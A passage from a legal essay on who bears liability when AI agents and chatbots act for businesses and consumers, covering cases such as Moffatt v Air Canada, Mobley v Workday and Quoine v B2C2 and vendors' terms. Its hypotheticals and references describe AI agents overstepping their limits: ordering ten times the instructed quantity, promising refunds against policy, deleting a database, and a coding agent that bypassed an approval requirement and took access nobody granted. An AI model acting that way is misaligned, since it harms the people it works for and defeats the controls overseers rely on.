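The control must be in a system that the agent cannot change, unlike the approval requirement that the coding agent in the Singapore discussions bypassed. An interface controls only the actions that pass through it, so it can block a refund payment but cannot stop the agent from telling a guest that the refund is on its way.

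Desai and Riedl find that the element missing from computer science is loyalty, and they want developers to train it into models. The law has a strong remedy for disloyalty between people. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital* (2014), a firm advised the buyers of a Monte Carlo hotel while secretly taking a €10 million commission from the seller, and the UK Supreme Court held that the commission belonged to the buyers. Software that steers its user to a partner shop owes the user no duty of loyalty, and the vendor that collects the partner's payment owes one only if the vendor is itself the user's agent. Better training might make such steering rarer, but it would not give the user a claim to the money.

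### What the hotel knows when only its software has been told

Agency law also treats a principal as knowing the facts its agent knows if they matter to the agent's job, a rule lawyers call imputed knowledge. If a guest tells a hotel receptionist that she has a severe nut allergy and the receptionist forgets to tell the kitchen, the hotel cannot defend itself by saying the chef didn't know. Without this rule, a company could avoid learning inconvenient facts by having junior staff receive them.

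DeMott thinks applying the rule to AI agents could "simplify litigation", because outsiders find it hard to prove what a company knew. Mik urges caution because the rule concerns what humans know, whereas a model stores what it learned in training across millions or billions of numerical settings, from which it is hard to extract any particular fact. People can also argue endlessly about whether software knows anything.

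Much depends on how the information reached the software. If the guest types her allergy into the hotel's messaging agent, there is a dated record of it in a channel the hotel chose for guests' messages. A court could hold the hotel to the message without deciding whether the software "knew" about the allergy. In most American states, UETA treats an electronic message as received when it reaches the right system, even if no person is aware of it. Receipt is not quite the same as knowledge, but a hotel that invites guests to write to its software and then ignores their messages has been careless, whatever its staff knew.

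Applying the rule to training data would be far less reasonable. The Restatement's version includes facts that an agent learned at school or in an earlier job. An AI model may have processed a large part of the internet, with items such as an old news report that one brand of lamp overheats. If all of that counted as the hotel's knowledge, the hotel would be treated as knowing much of what has been published online. The model might also produce the report one day and not the next, so a court could not easily decide whether to treat it as known on the day of the purchase. The Singapore courts in *Quoine v B2C2* refused to attribute trading programs' supposed knowledge to their users, though those programs were much simpler.

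### Moffatt v Air Canada

The best-known decision on a chatbot's statement to a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The tribunal decides small claims, mostly without lawyers, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But according to the bereavement travel page it linked to, the airline would not consider requests after the trip.

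Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for $794.98 (all sums in Canadian dollars) and, a few days later, a return flight for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had said on the phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline over the next months. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Moffatt then brought a claim for $880.

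Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, summarized this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", a phrase that was his and not the airline's, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada's actual argument would have been weak even if a person had given the answer, since companies are regularly held responsible for what their staff tell customers.

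The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was a business serving a consumer. Its statement was wrong, and it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable because nothing showed customers that one part of the website was more trustworthy than another. The statement caused a loss because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute knowing that the full fare would apply. Air Canada also relied on its standard terms, but the tribunal rejected that defence because the airline never produced them.

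The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, the difference between the $1,630.36 it calculated Moffatt had paid and the $979.48 the flights would have cost at $380 each plus taxes and charges. The two ticket prices add up to $1,640.36, so the award appears to be ten dollars short. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

The tribunal never decided that the chatbot had made a contract. But the award was about the same size as it would have been if the chatbot's answer had been a binding promise, because Moffatt's loss from relying on the answer was almost exactly the missing discount.

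### The hotel's $900 refund

In the hotel case, the guest complains after her stay, and the agent promises her $900 against hotel policy. *Moffatt* helps her because the hotel can hardly deny responsibility for its own messaging service. But Moffatt spent money because of the chatbot's answer, and the guest had already paid for her room when the agent made its promise, so she may recover nothing for negligent misrepresentation. However, if her card company would have returned $400 had she disputed the charge in time, and she let the deadline pass because of the hotel's promise, she could claim the $400.

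The guest's best claim also depends on how the message is worded. "Our policy entitles you to $900" is a false statement of fact, much like the chatbot's answer about bereavement fares. "We will refund you $900" is a promise, and breaking a promise is not in itself a misrepresentation, so a guest who received that message would do better suing for breach of contract.

For a contract, she must have given something in return. If the agent offered the money to settle her complaint and she accepted, giving up the complaint is normally enough. A promise made only as a gesture of goodwill is not a contract, although American courts can sometimes enforce a promise if the other side reasonably relied on it.

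If a receptionist had made the promise, the hotel would argue that she had no authority to break its policy, and the guest would answer that the hotel had put her in charge of complaints. Under the tool view, the promise is the hotel's own, so the court skips the question of authority and asks whether the guest could reasonably take the promise as serious. Under either approach, the guest would probably get the $900 if her stay had cost $1,200, but would have much more trouble if it had cost $200. A notice on the chat page that only the manager can approve refunds above $100 would also defeat most claims, because the guest could not then reasonably believe a promise of a larger refund.

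Commentators in 2026, including Mik, Desai and Riedl, still use *Moffatt* as their example, and no higher court in England or the United States appears to have decided since that case whether a chatbot's promise binds the business behind it. The American ruling closest in date, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), concerned defamation. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT warned its users about errors and the journalist had not believed the story. Air Canada's customers had much more reason to trust its chatbot, which was answering on the airline's behalf about its own fares.

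### When a chatbot's false statement counts as the company's own

Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, points out that English misrepresentation law depends on human intention and agency, and autonomous systems make both harder to find. The UKJT statement responds by looking for a person or company behind the words. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a business may be liable for a chatbot's false statement if it holds the chatbot out as communicating on its behalf, or if it represents, expressly or by implication, that the chatbot's statements are true. A business that puts a chatbot on its website may well imply that it has authorised the information there, and a court would probably treat the chatbot's statements as made by or for the business. A person who merely passes on text as AI output, without knowing or believing anything about it, probably takes no responsibility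 for its accuracy.

A business can also become responsible for a statement by adopting it, as A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* notes. If the hotel's night manager emails the guest that the assistant explained her refund correctly, the hotel has adopted the assistant's explanation.

The English approach differs from *Moffatt* in how a claimant proves carelessness. The taskforce suggests looking at the careless acts that allowed the false output, such as decisions in design, testing and deployment, rather than the output itself. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the tribunal inferred a lack of reasonable care from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it. An English customer might have to find out how the business had tested its chatbot, which would cost far more than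 a $900 refund.

Someone in Moffatt's position would have an easier claim in England. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, if a business's false statement leads a customer to make a contract with it, the business must pay damages unless it proves that it believed the statement on reasonable grounds. A business whose chatbot invented a policy will struggle to prove that, since nobody there believed the policy existed. The hotel's guest could not use this rule, because she made her contract before the agent wrote to her.

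Other claims need more human involvement. Deceit requires a false statement that its maker does not believe to be true. The taskforce thinks a person would be liable in deceit for an AI's statement only if they knew enough about what the AI would tell people and intended others to act on it, or were reckless about its truth. Defamation depends on who published the words, and the taskforce suggests that a business may have done so if someone there reviewed them or if it deployed the AI to publish statements to the public. None of these claims makes the business vicariously liable for the chatbot as it would be for an employee, because vicarious liability requires a person who did wrong.

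Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* advises organisations to tell users that a chatbot is AI, that it may be inaccurate, and that it does not express the organisation's views. Such a warning makes it harder for a customer to show that they reasonably relied on the chatbot's answers. The warning seems weaker where the chatbot is the only way to claim a refund, because a business that sends every complaint to a chatbot can hardly expect customers to ignore its answers. English law also lets a business exclude liability for misrepresentation only if the exclusion is reasonable.

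### Mobley v Workday: the vendor as agent

A court in California is considering a claim that the company supplying the software, rather than the software itself, is the agent. This avoids the problem of personhood because a company can be an agent.

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

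The federal statutes Mobley relied on mainly regulate employers, but they define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Workday replied that it was only a software vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court, N.D. California, let the claim go ahead. She held that an employer's agent can itself be liable if the employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's tools did this by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. It made no difference that Workday used AI instead of a person reading CVs.

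Not every supplier would be an agent under this test. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. An email provider that delivers a rejection has taken no part in it either.

Judge Lin also considered a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling them what it does. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so unless the vendor could be liable as their agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination for lack of supporting facts. She also rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday did not find candidates for employers. His remaining theory was disparate impact, which means that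 a practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, regardless of intent.

Ordinary agency law requires the principal to have a right to control the agent. This requirement is difficult to apply to Workday because employers cannot inspect its decision rules, and Judge Lin observed that Workday was not alleged to be under its customers' tight control. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) argues that employers keep the right of control even if they rarely use it. They can switch features off, change the settings, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract, and under the Restatement a principal need not control an agent's professional judgement. The argument is reasonable, but it would also fit many software subscriptions, so the distinction between an agent and a mere supplier has to depend mostly on whether the customer has delegated a real decision.

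The ruling depends on the words "any agent" in discrimination statutes, so it does not make software vendors agents for contracts, but it does suggest when one might be. A vendor that sells the hotel a purchasing program that the hotel sets up and runs looks like a seller of tools, while one that takes over the hotel's purchasing and chooses suppliers and quantities with its own software looks more like a traditional buying agent. Its contract may deny that it is an agent, but as Chang notes, agency under the Restatement depends on the facts of a relationship, not its label. As an agent, the vendor would owe the hotel loyalty and have to hand over any secret commission. If it ordered 5,000 lamps without actual or apparent authority, the order would not bind the hotel, but the seller could sue the vendor for claiming authority it lacked, and the vendor, unlike the software, might be able to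 pay.

Three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group, after Workday disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 she held that Workday could also face claims under California law from people who lived and applied elsewhere, because it had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She also let a claim proceed that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in their employment history.

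More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026 the company asked Judge Lin to break up that group and not to allow wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those who joined. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

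## When the agent agrees to something nobody wanted

The hotel asked for 500 lamps and its agent ordered 5,000. Once a court has attributed the order to the hotel, it is no defence that nobody there wanted so many. Courts normally hold buyers to careless orders, such as one with an extra zero typed on the form. UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law on Automated Contracting starts from the same principle, that a business using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of what the system produces.

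The hotel may not have to pay the whole $200,000. If it refuses 4,500 of the lamps, the seller can claim what the refusal cost it. A seller that makes $8 on each lamp, and can get as many lamps as it can sell, would claim about $36,000, which is still more than the $20,000 the hotel meant to spend. To avoid that claim, the hotel needs a rule that releases it from the contract.

### Mistakes the other side knows about

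In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), London merchants offered 30,000 hare skins at a price per pound when they meant per piece. There were about three skins to the pound, so the offer was roughly a third of the intended price. The trade sold skins by the piece, and the parties had negotiated on that basis. The court refused to enforce the offer because the buyer could not reasonably have thought it was genuine.

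The Singapore courts applied the same rule to a website in *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005). An employee had accidentally priced laser printers at S$66 instead of S$3,854, and six friends ordered 1,606 of them overnight. The contracts were void, meaning they had never legally existed, because the buyers knew the price was a mistake. Deliberately ignoring an obvious error also counts as knowing about it.

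The mistake must concern a term of the contract, such as the price or the quantity. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), two companies settled a claim over a delayed ship. Statoil's employee had the wrong date for when unloading finished, and the other side noticed and kept quiet. The English High Court still enforced the settlement, because the date was a reason for agreeing to it, not one of its terms.

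Singapore law has a second, more flexible rule for a party that should have known of the other side's mistake but did not. If that party also behaved unconscionably, the court can treat the contract as voidable, meaning it stands until the mistaken party cancels it. A judge can refuse cancellation when somebody else has bought the goods in good faith. English judges doubt that they can treat a contract as voidable for this kind of mistake.

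American law is, in theory, more generous to the mistaken party. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* applies the Restatement (Second) of Contracts' standard test for escaping a contract made by mistake to shopping agents. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and seriously affect the mistaken party, who must not have borne the risk of it. It must also be true either that the other side had reason to know of the mistake or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. In the paper's example, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. If the agent mentioned the Texas conference in a note to the French hotel, the hotel arguably had reason to know of the mistake.

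The unconscionability condition can help the party who made the mistake even if the other side did nothing wrong. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper misprinted the price of a used Jaguar as $25,995 instead of $37,995. California's highest court let the dealer out of the sale even though the buyer had not known of the error. For users of AI agents, the condition about risk is harder to satisfy. A seller will argue that anyone who lets software shop without checking its orders has accepted the risk of mistakes. Stern and Greenwood leave open whether that risk is now so well known that users bear it.

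### The trades in Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the leading decision on contractual mistake when software makes the contract for both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also the main trader on it. One of its programs used prices from other exchanges to place orders, which made up about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades.

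On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program, which lost contact with the other exchanges and stopped placing orders. Over the next six days the existing orders to exchange ether for bitcoin ran low. Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. With few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that they might be unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

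The best price available came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software set its prices from other orders on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when there were too few orders to go by. The market price was about 0.04. In 13 trades around midnight on 19 April, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Most of the bitcoin came from Pulsar's account, which held only about 13.5 bitcoin.

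At 6:15 the next morning B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract because Quoine's terms made a completed order irreversible. Another clause let Quoine cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it appeared only in a risk statement on Quoine's website, and the courts held that it had never become part of the contract. Quoine's main remaining defence was that the trades were invalid because its customers had made them by mistake.

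### What the programmer knew

Four of the five judges rejected this defence. They found no mistake about a term, because both programs had done exactly what they were programmed to do. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not fail, but that was a mistake about the circumstances, like Statoil's mistake about the date.

That was probably enough to decide the case, but the majority went on to consider what B2C2 knew. Nobody there knew about the trades until the morning, so the judges looked at Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the program. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake. Anything he learned between then and the contract also counted. A trader who discovers a fault and leaves the program running to profit from it would therefore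 lose.

Boonen first set the fallback price much higher, then cut it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. He wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in abnormal conditions, and he did not see trades at that price as a real possibility. His email showed only what he knew after the trades. The majority also refused to let the traders review the deals afterwards, because they had chosen automatic trading and had not bargained for a right to review.

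The trades therefore stood, and Quoine was liable for breach of contract, with damages to be assessed at a later hearing. The trial judge had already refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much that doing so would have caused substantial hardship.

### What a reasonable trader would have thought

Jonathan Mance, a retired UK Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore, dissented. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term but would have used the court's more flexible power to set the trades aside. His test was whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have thought the trades resulted from anything but a serious error, and B2C2's email made it obvious that none could.

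Lord Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords", and did not think that people who use a computer accept whatever it does when it plainly malfunctions. He also did not think Quoine's carelessness should decide the case, because Quoine would have had the same problem without being at fault if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

He would have protected third parties by refusing to set trades aside where innocent buyers would suffer. B2C2's software had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, but nobody argued that this prevented the reversal.

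Lord Mance's answer seems better on these facts. The price was 250 times too high, both sides knew within hours that something had gone wrong, and B2C2 had not shown that reversing the trades would harm it or anyone else.

### Applying Quoine to AI agents

The majority's test relies on B2C2's software being deterministic, so that a court could trace a trade to the programmer's reason for it. Suppose instead that the lamp shop has its own AI agent, which persuades the hotel's agent to pay $400 for a $40 lamp. Nobody at the shop, its vendor or the model developer chose that price, and no programmer had thought about who would accept it.

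The shop could then keep the money because nobody there knew of the mistake. The IMDA group worried that companies controlling an agent could disclaim liability by arguing that it had behaved unexpectedly. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had raised a similar objection to the trial judgment in *Quoine*, arguing that any company that automated its contracts would become immune from the rule on mistake. The majority on appeal replied that a programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake, but with an AI agent, nobody may have foreseen even that.

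A court could adapt the test by looking at what the shop knew when it set up and instructed the agent. The test would then cover a shop that told its agent to look for confused buyers, but not one whose agent learned without being told that confused buyers pay more, unless the shop noticed and let it continue.

Lord Mance's test does not depend on a programmer, so it applies to AI agents unchanged. But as the IMDA group pointed out, the result is uncertain because it depends on what a judge thinks is commercially reasonable on the particular facts. A price 250 times too high is an easy case, but a price of $70 for a $40 lamp is not. The seller must decide whether to ship the goods before it knows whether the contract will stand. Meanwhile, the hotel can watch the market, and if lamps become cheaper the following week, it has an incentive to claim that its order was a mistake.

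### Error rules in statutes

Section 10 of UETA, the American model statute, deals with errors in electronic messages. Its first rule applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting them. Suppose the shop has agreed to confirm any order above 1,000 units with a named manager at the hotel, but ships an order of 5,000 lamps without doing so. If the hotel followed the procedure and the check would have revealed the error, the hotel can avoid being bound by the order.

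Another rule protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's software, such as a shopper who types 100 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page. She can undo the order if the software gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must tell the seller promptly and return the goods as instructed, and she must not have used or benefited from them. Sellers cannot remove this right by contract.

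Stern and Greenwood read the rule more widely, as letting a customer reverse a purchase when her own shopping agent made the error and gave her no chance to correct it. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes a similar view. But the wording covers only an error "made by the individual", and the drafters' official comment treats an electronic agent's error as a system error, which does not trigger this right. Unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure, the ordinary law of mistake governs. The rule cannot help the hotel either, because the hotel is a business and its own software made the error.

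Consumers in Britain and the European Union often have a simpler remedy. They can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so it does not matter whether a person or an agent made the mistake. The right does not cover hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so the traveller who needed Paris, Texas, could not use it. The United States has no general right of this kind for online shopping.

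### The Model Law's rule on unexpected actions

Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law is the only one of these rules written with AI in mind. It is optional, so a country can enact the rest of the Model Law without it. Under Article 8, when one party's automated system takes an action that party could not reasonably have expected, the other party cannot rely on the action if it knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

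According to UNCITRAL's guide, a court judges the first condition objectively, as of the time of the action, considering the type of contract and the parties' past dealings. During the drafting, delegates described an unexpected action as one that the party would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms, had it known. The article covers AI that works as designed but produces a surprising result, as well as programming errors and interference by outsiders. It does not cover a person's typing errors. The parties can agree on a different rule.

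A court applying article 8 would not need to identify a programmer or decide whether the mistake concerned a term. It might still have trouble with *Quoine*, because no one at B2C2 knew about the trades, and the article does not settle what a business can "reasonably be expected" to know overnight.

Gilbert + Tobin criticises the reliance on reasonable expectations because AI can be expected to behave unexpectedly. Taken literally, this would make the first condition impossible to meet, especially for a hotel whose vendor had warned it that the agent might exceed its instructions. But under the guide, courts should look at the particular action, and a hotel may expect occasional errors without expecting an order ten times too large.

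### Agreeing on a way out beforehand

Businesses that trade regularly can avoid most of this uncertainty by agreeing on a right to cancel. In the IMDA paper's example, a company whose staff review its agents' purchases once a week might negotiate a right to reverse any purchase within a week.

*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers wording that businesses can put in their contracts to deal with an "unexpected outcome". It is a working draft prepared in collaboration with UNCITRAL, and the European Law Institute has not adopted it. The parties can define an unexpected outcome as an action outside the limits in their contract, one that was not reasonable to expect, or one that departs from the settings the user gave the system. They can also choose whether the user is not bound by such an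 outcome or is bound unless it objects promptly.

The hotel would prefer a definition based on its own settings, because it had told its agent to buy 500. The shop should resist this unless it can see those settings, because otherwise the hotel could disown an order by citing a limit the shop didn't know about. One version also lets the user adopt an unexpected order if it likes the result. The hotel could then wait to see how lamp prices move before deciding whether to keep the order, though a short deadline for notice reduces this advantage.

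### Which facts would release the hotel

The hotel has one advantage over Quoine. Its agent got the quantity wrong, and quantity is a term of the contract, so *Statoil* should not prevent the hotel from relying on the mistake. The hotel must still show that the shop knew of the mistake or, where the law accepts that as enough, that the shop should have known.

| Facts of the order | Majority's test in *Quoine* | Lord Mance's test or article 8 |
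|---|---|---|
| 5,000 lamps at the listed $40, for a large hotel company | Hotel bound | Hotel bound |
| The same order, with delivery to a single 60-room hotel | Bound, unless someone at the shop noticed or had planned to profit from such errors | Probably released |
| The hotel's agent agrees to pay $400 for a $40 lamp | Bound, unless the shop set out to catch mistaken buyers | Probably released |
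| The shop's software marks the order as a likely error and then accepts it | Released if staff saw the mark before accepting; otherwise doubtful | Probably released |

If the order is at the listed price, only the quantity can alert the shop to the mistake. The shop may know how many rooms the hotel has, or that the hotel has never ordered more than 300 of anything. What the shop's own software can do may also matter under Lord Mance's test and article 8. A simple checkout program can only check that the card works, but an AI agent that has read the hotel's website and past orders has enough information to notice the problem, so a court might reasonably expect more from a business that uses one.

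Under the American test, the hotel could also argue that enforcement would be unconscionable. This argument is unlikely to succeed once the shop has packed and sent 5,000 lamps, but it is more plausible if the hotel calls within the hour, when cancelling costs the shop only its profit.

### When a payment by an agent is unauthorised

A consumer may recover the money more easily from her bank than from the shop, because banks must generally refund payments that a customer did not authorise. Legislators wrote these rules mainly with stolen cards and passwords in mind. A customer who uses an AI agent has deliberately given it access to her account, and the agent has then bought something she did not ask for.

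Stern and Greenwood imagine an agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. If the mugs cost $100 each, the customer has spent $9,900 more than she intended.

Regulation E is the main rule for payments from an American bank account, including debit card payments. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer made it without actual authority and she received no benefit from it. But if she gave that person the means of access, she is responsible for whatever they do with it, even if they exceed their authority, until she tells the bank to stop accepting their payments. Regulation E refers to persons, and an AI agent may not count as one. But a court that saw the agent as her tool would treat the payment as her own, so she would bear the loss either way. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law between user and bank is largely settled on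 this point, and the greater legal risk lies in disputes between the user and the platform that made the payment.

Federal law limits a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use is authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company gave a pilot a card to buy fuel for certain flights, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. A federal appeals court made the company pay because giving him the card had made him appear to have authority. A customer who stores her card with a shopping agent is in much the same position. She may do better by refusing the mugs when they arrive, since a charge for goods she did not accept can be a billing error that the card company must investigate.

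British and EU rules are more favourable to her. The law firm Ashurst explains that under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 contain the same rule, which also allows consent to a series of payments. Giving an agent access may not count as consenting to this payment. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must refund it promptly and can normally charge her at most £35 in Britain or €50 in the EU. She loses that protection if she was grossly negligent, and a bank may argue that she was if she gave the agent her password in breach of the bank's terms.

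The bank could also argue that she consented to a series of payments when she set up the agent. That argument would be good if the agent had bought one mug for $120, but poor if it had bought 100 mugs. She would have another remedy if the payment was made by card. Both sets of rules let a payer reclaim a payment taken by a merchant if she had not approved an exact amount and the sum was more than she could reasonably have expected. She has eight weeks to ask for the refund. The rule fits cases such as a car-hire firm adding charges to a customer's card, but its wording also seems to cover an agent's overspending.

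Most online payments in Britain and the EU also require strong customer authentication, which means two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. Proof of Talk's *Agentic commerce when the buyer is software* quotes the solicitor Rob Bratby, who interprets the principle as requiring a human to authenticate each payment or authorise a defined series. If a bank skips a check that the law requires and the payment turns out to be unauthorised, the customer pays nothing unless she acted fraudulently.

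Regulators have not yet said how these rules apply when an agent exceeds a spending limit. Freshfields (2026) suggests that the UK might copy its existing scheme for refunding customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money. Under that scheme, the sending and receiving banks share the refund equally, up to £85,000. This would be a sensible model for an agent tricked by a fraudster, but the mugs case involves no fraud, and the shop supplied what the agent ordered. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that a government consultation in July 2026 asked whether the rules on consent and unauthorised payments should change for agents.

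A refund from the bank does not cancel the contract with the shop. If the order binds the customer, the shop can still sue her for its loss, so she also needs a way out of the contract, such as the 14-day right to cancel.

### Evidence of what the user asked for

The law firm Osborne Clarke expects payment disputes to depend on whether the user authorised the payee, the amount and the timing, and whether anyone can prove that authorisation. Technology companies have been writing standards for this proof. According to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026), four major standards (x402, AP2, ACP and MPP) appeared within about a year, each covering a different layer of the payment process.

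AP2, which Google published in September 2025, records the user's instruction in the most detail. If the user is present, she signs a digital record of the exact goods and price. If the agent will buy later without her, she signs her conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline. ACP, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, gives the shop a payment token that works only at that shop and only up to a maximum amount. The token shows how much the agent could spend but little about what the user wanted. With x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed, the owner's digital wallet signs a transfer of digital currency. The signature proves that the wallet paid but doesn't prove that its owner wanted the goods.

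Mastercard and Visa have introduced their own systems, in which an agent pays with a token instead of the card number. The network can tie the token to one agent and to the user's limits, and refuse any payment that doesn't match. Mastercard has also worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, a record that links the user's identity and instructions to the resulting purchase.

These technical standards do not change who legally bears a loss, but the records they produce could decide a case. If the customer signed for 100 mugs, she will find it hard to convince her bank that she never consented. If she signed for one, a British or European bank will find it hard to refuse a refund, though an American bank could still refuse because she gave the agent access.

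The same record could release the hotel from its contract with the lamp shop. If the order for 5,000 lamps arrives with a signed limit of 500, the shop can see the hotel's real intention and cannot reasonably believe that the hotel wants more. A signed instruction to "find good lamps for the new wing by June" would help much less, because it gives the shop no number to compare with the order.

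## How vendors' terms move the loss to the customer

The deleted booking database costs the hotel $300,000, and there is no shop or bank that might have to refund the money. The hotel's claim is against the vendor that supplied the agent, under a contract that the vendor wrote and the hotel probably accepted by ticking a box. In such contracts, vendors usually promise very little about what the agent will do, so a customer may have no grounds to sue. The contracts also limit how much a customer with a good claim can recover.

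The hotel's vendor is fictional, but real vendors publish their terms. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest model developers, sell to businesses on one set of terms and to individuals on another. Google Cloud and Microsoft have for years followed a similar pattern in their standard business agreements, capping their liability at roughly one year's fees.

### Who answers for what the agent does

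OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make the customer responsible for the actions an agent takes and the content it shares "on your behalf". The customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give the agent, and must set limits and review the agent's actions with a degree of care that suits the task. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the customer is responsible for the transaction and must promptly raise the error with their bank or payment provider. These rules apply to both businesses and individuals, and they override OpenAI's main agreement if the two conflict.

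A customer can still dispute whether the agent acted "on your behalf". If the hotel asked its agent to remove duplicate bookings and the agent deleted everything, the hotel could argue that destroying its records was not acting on its behalf. This argument is weak if the hotel gave the agent permission to delete, because the clause is based on the access the customer chose to give. It is stronger if the agent obtained access that nobody gave it, as the coding agent in the Singapore discussions did.

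Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all "Actions", meaning anything the service does for the user beyond producing text, such as operating software. The user accepts that Actions may not "operate as you intended" and should not rely on them without checking independently. A user can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent's action has usually taken effect before anyone could check it. To check it in time, the user would have to approve each step beforehand, which is the work most people buy an agent to avoid.

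Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses, make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. The customer must also decide whether the model's output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. The terms have no separate clause on the model's actions.

### What the vendor promises

To win damages for breach of contract, the hotel must show that the vendor broke a promise. The law normally adds some promises to a contract. American sales law, for example, implies that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, and English law implies that a business will provide services with reasonable care and skill. But Anthropic disclaims all implied promises to business customers as far as the law allows and supplies its services "as is".

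OpenAI gives business customers slightly more protection. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, it warrants that its services will work in all material respects as its documentation describes. If the documentation said that an agent asks for confirmation before deleting files, and the agent did not ask, the customer could sue for breach of that warranty. But OpenAI accepts no liability for beta features, and companies often release new agent features as betas.

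If the vendor broke no promise, the hotel would have to claim that the vendor was negligent. Anthropic's liability limits expressly cover negligence too, and American courts often reject negligence claims that customers bring to get around their contracts.

### Caps and excluded losses

A vendor that breaks its contract rarely has to pay the customer's whole loss. The terms exclude certain kinds of loss, usually under the name "consequential" or "indirect" damages. These are roughly the losses that follow from the customer's other dealings, such as profits it would have made from its own customers. The terms then cap what the vendor owes for the rest.

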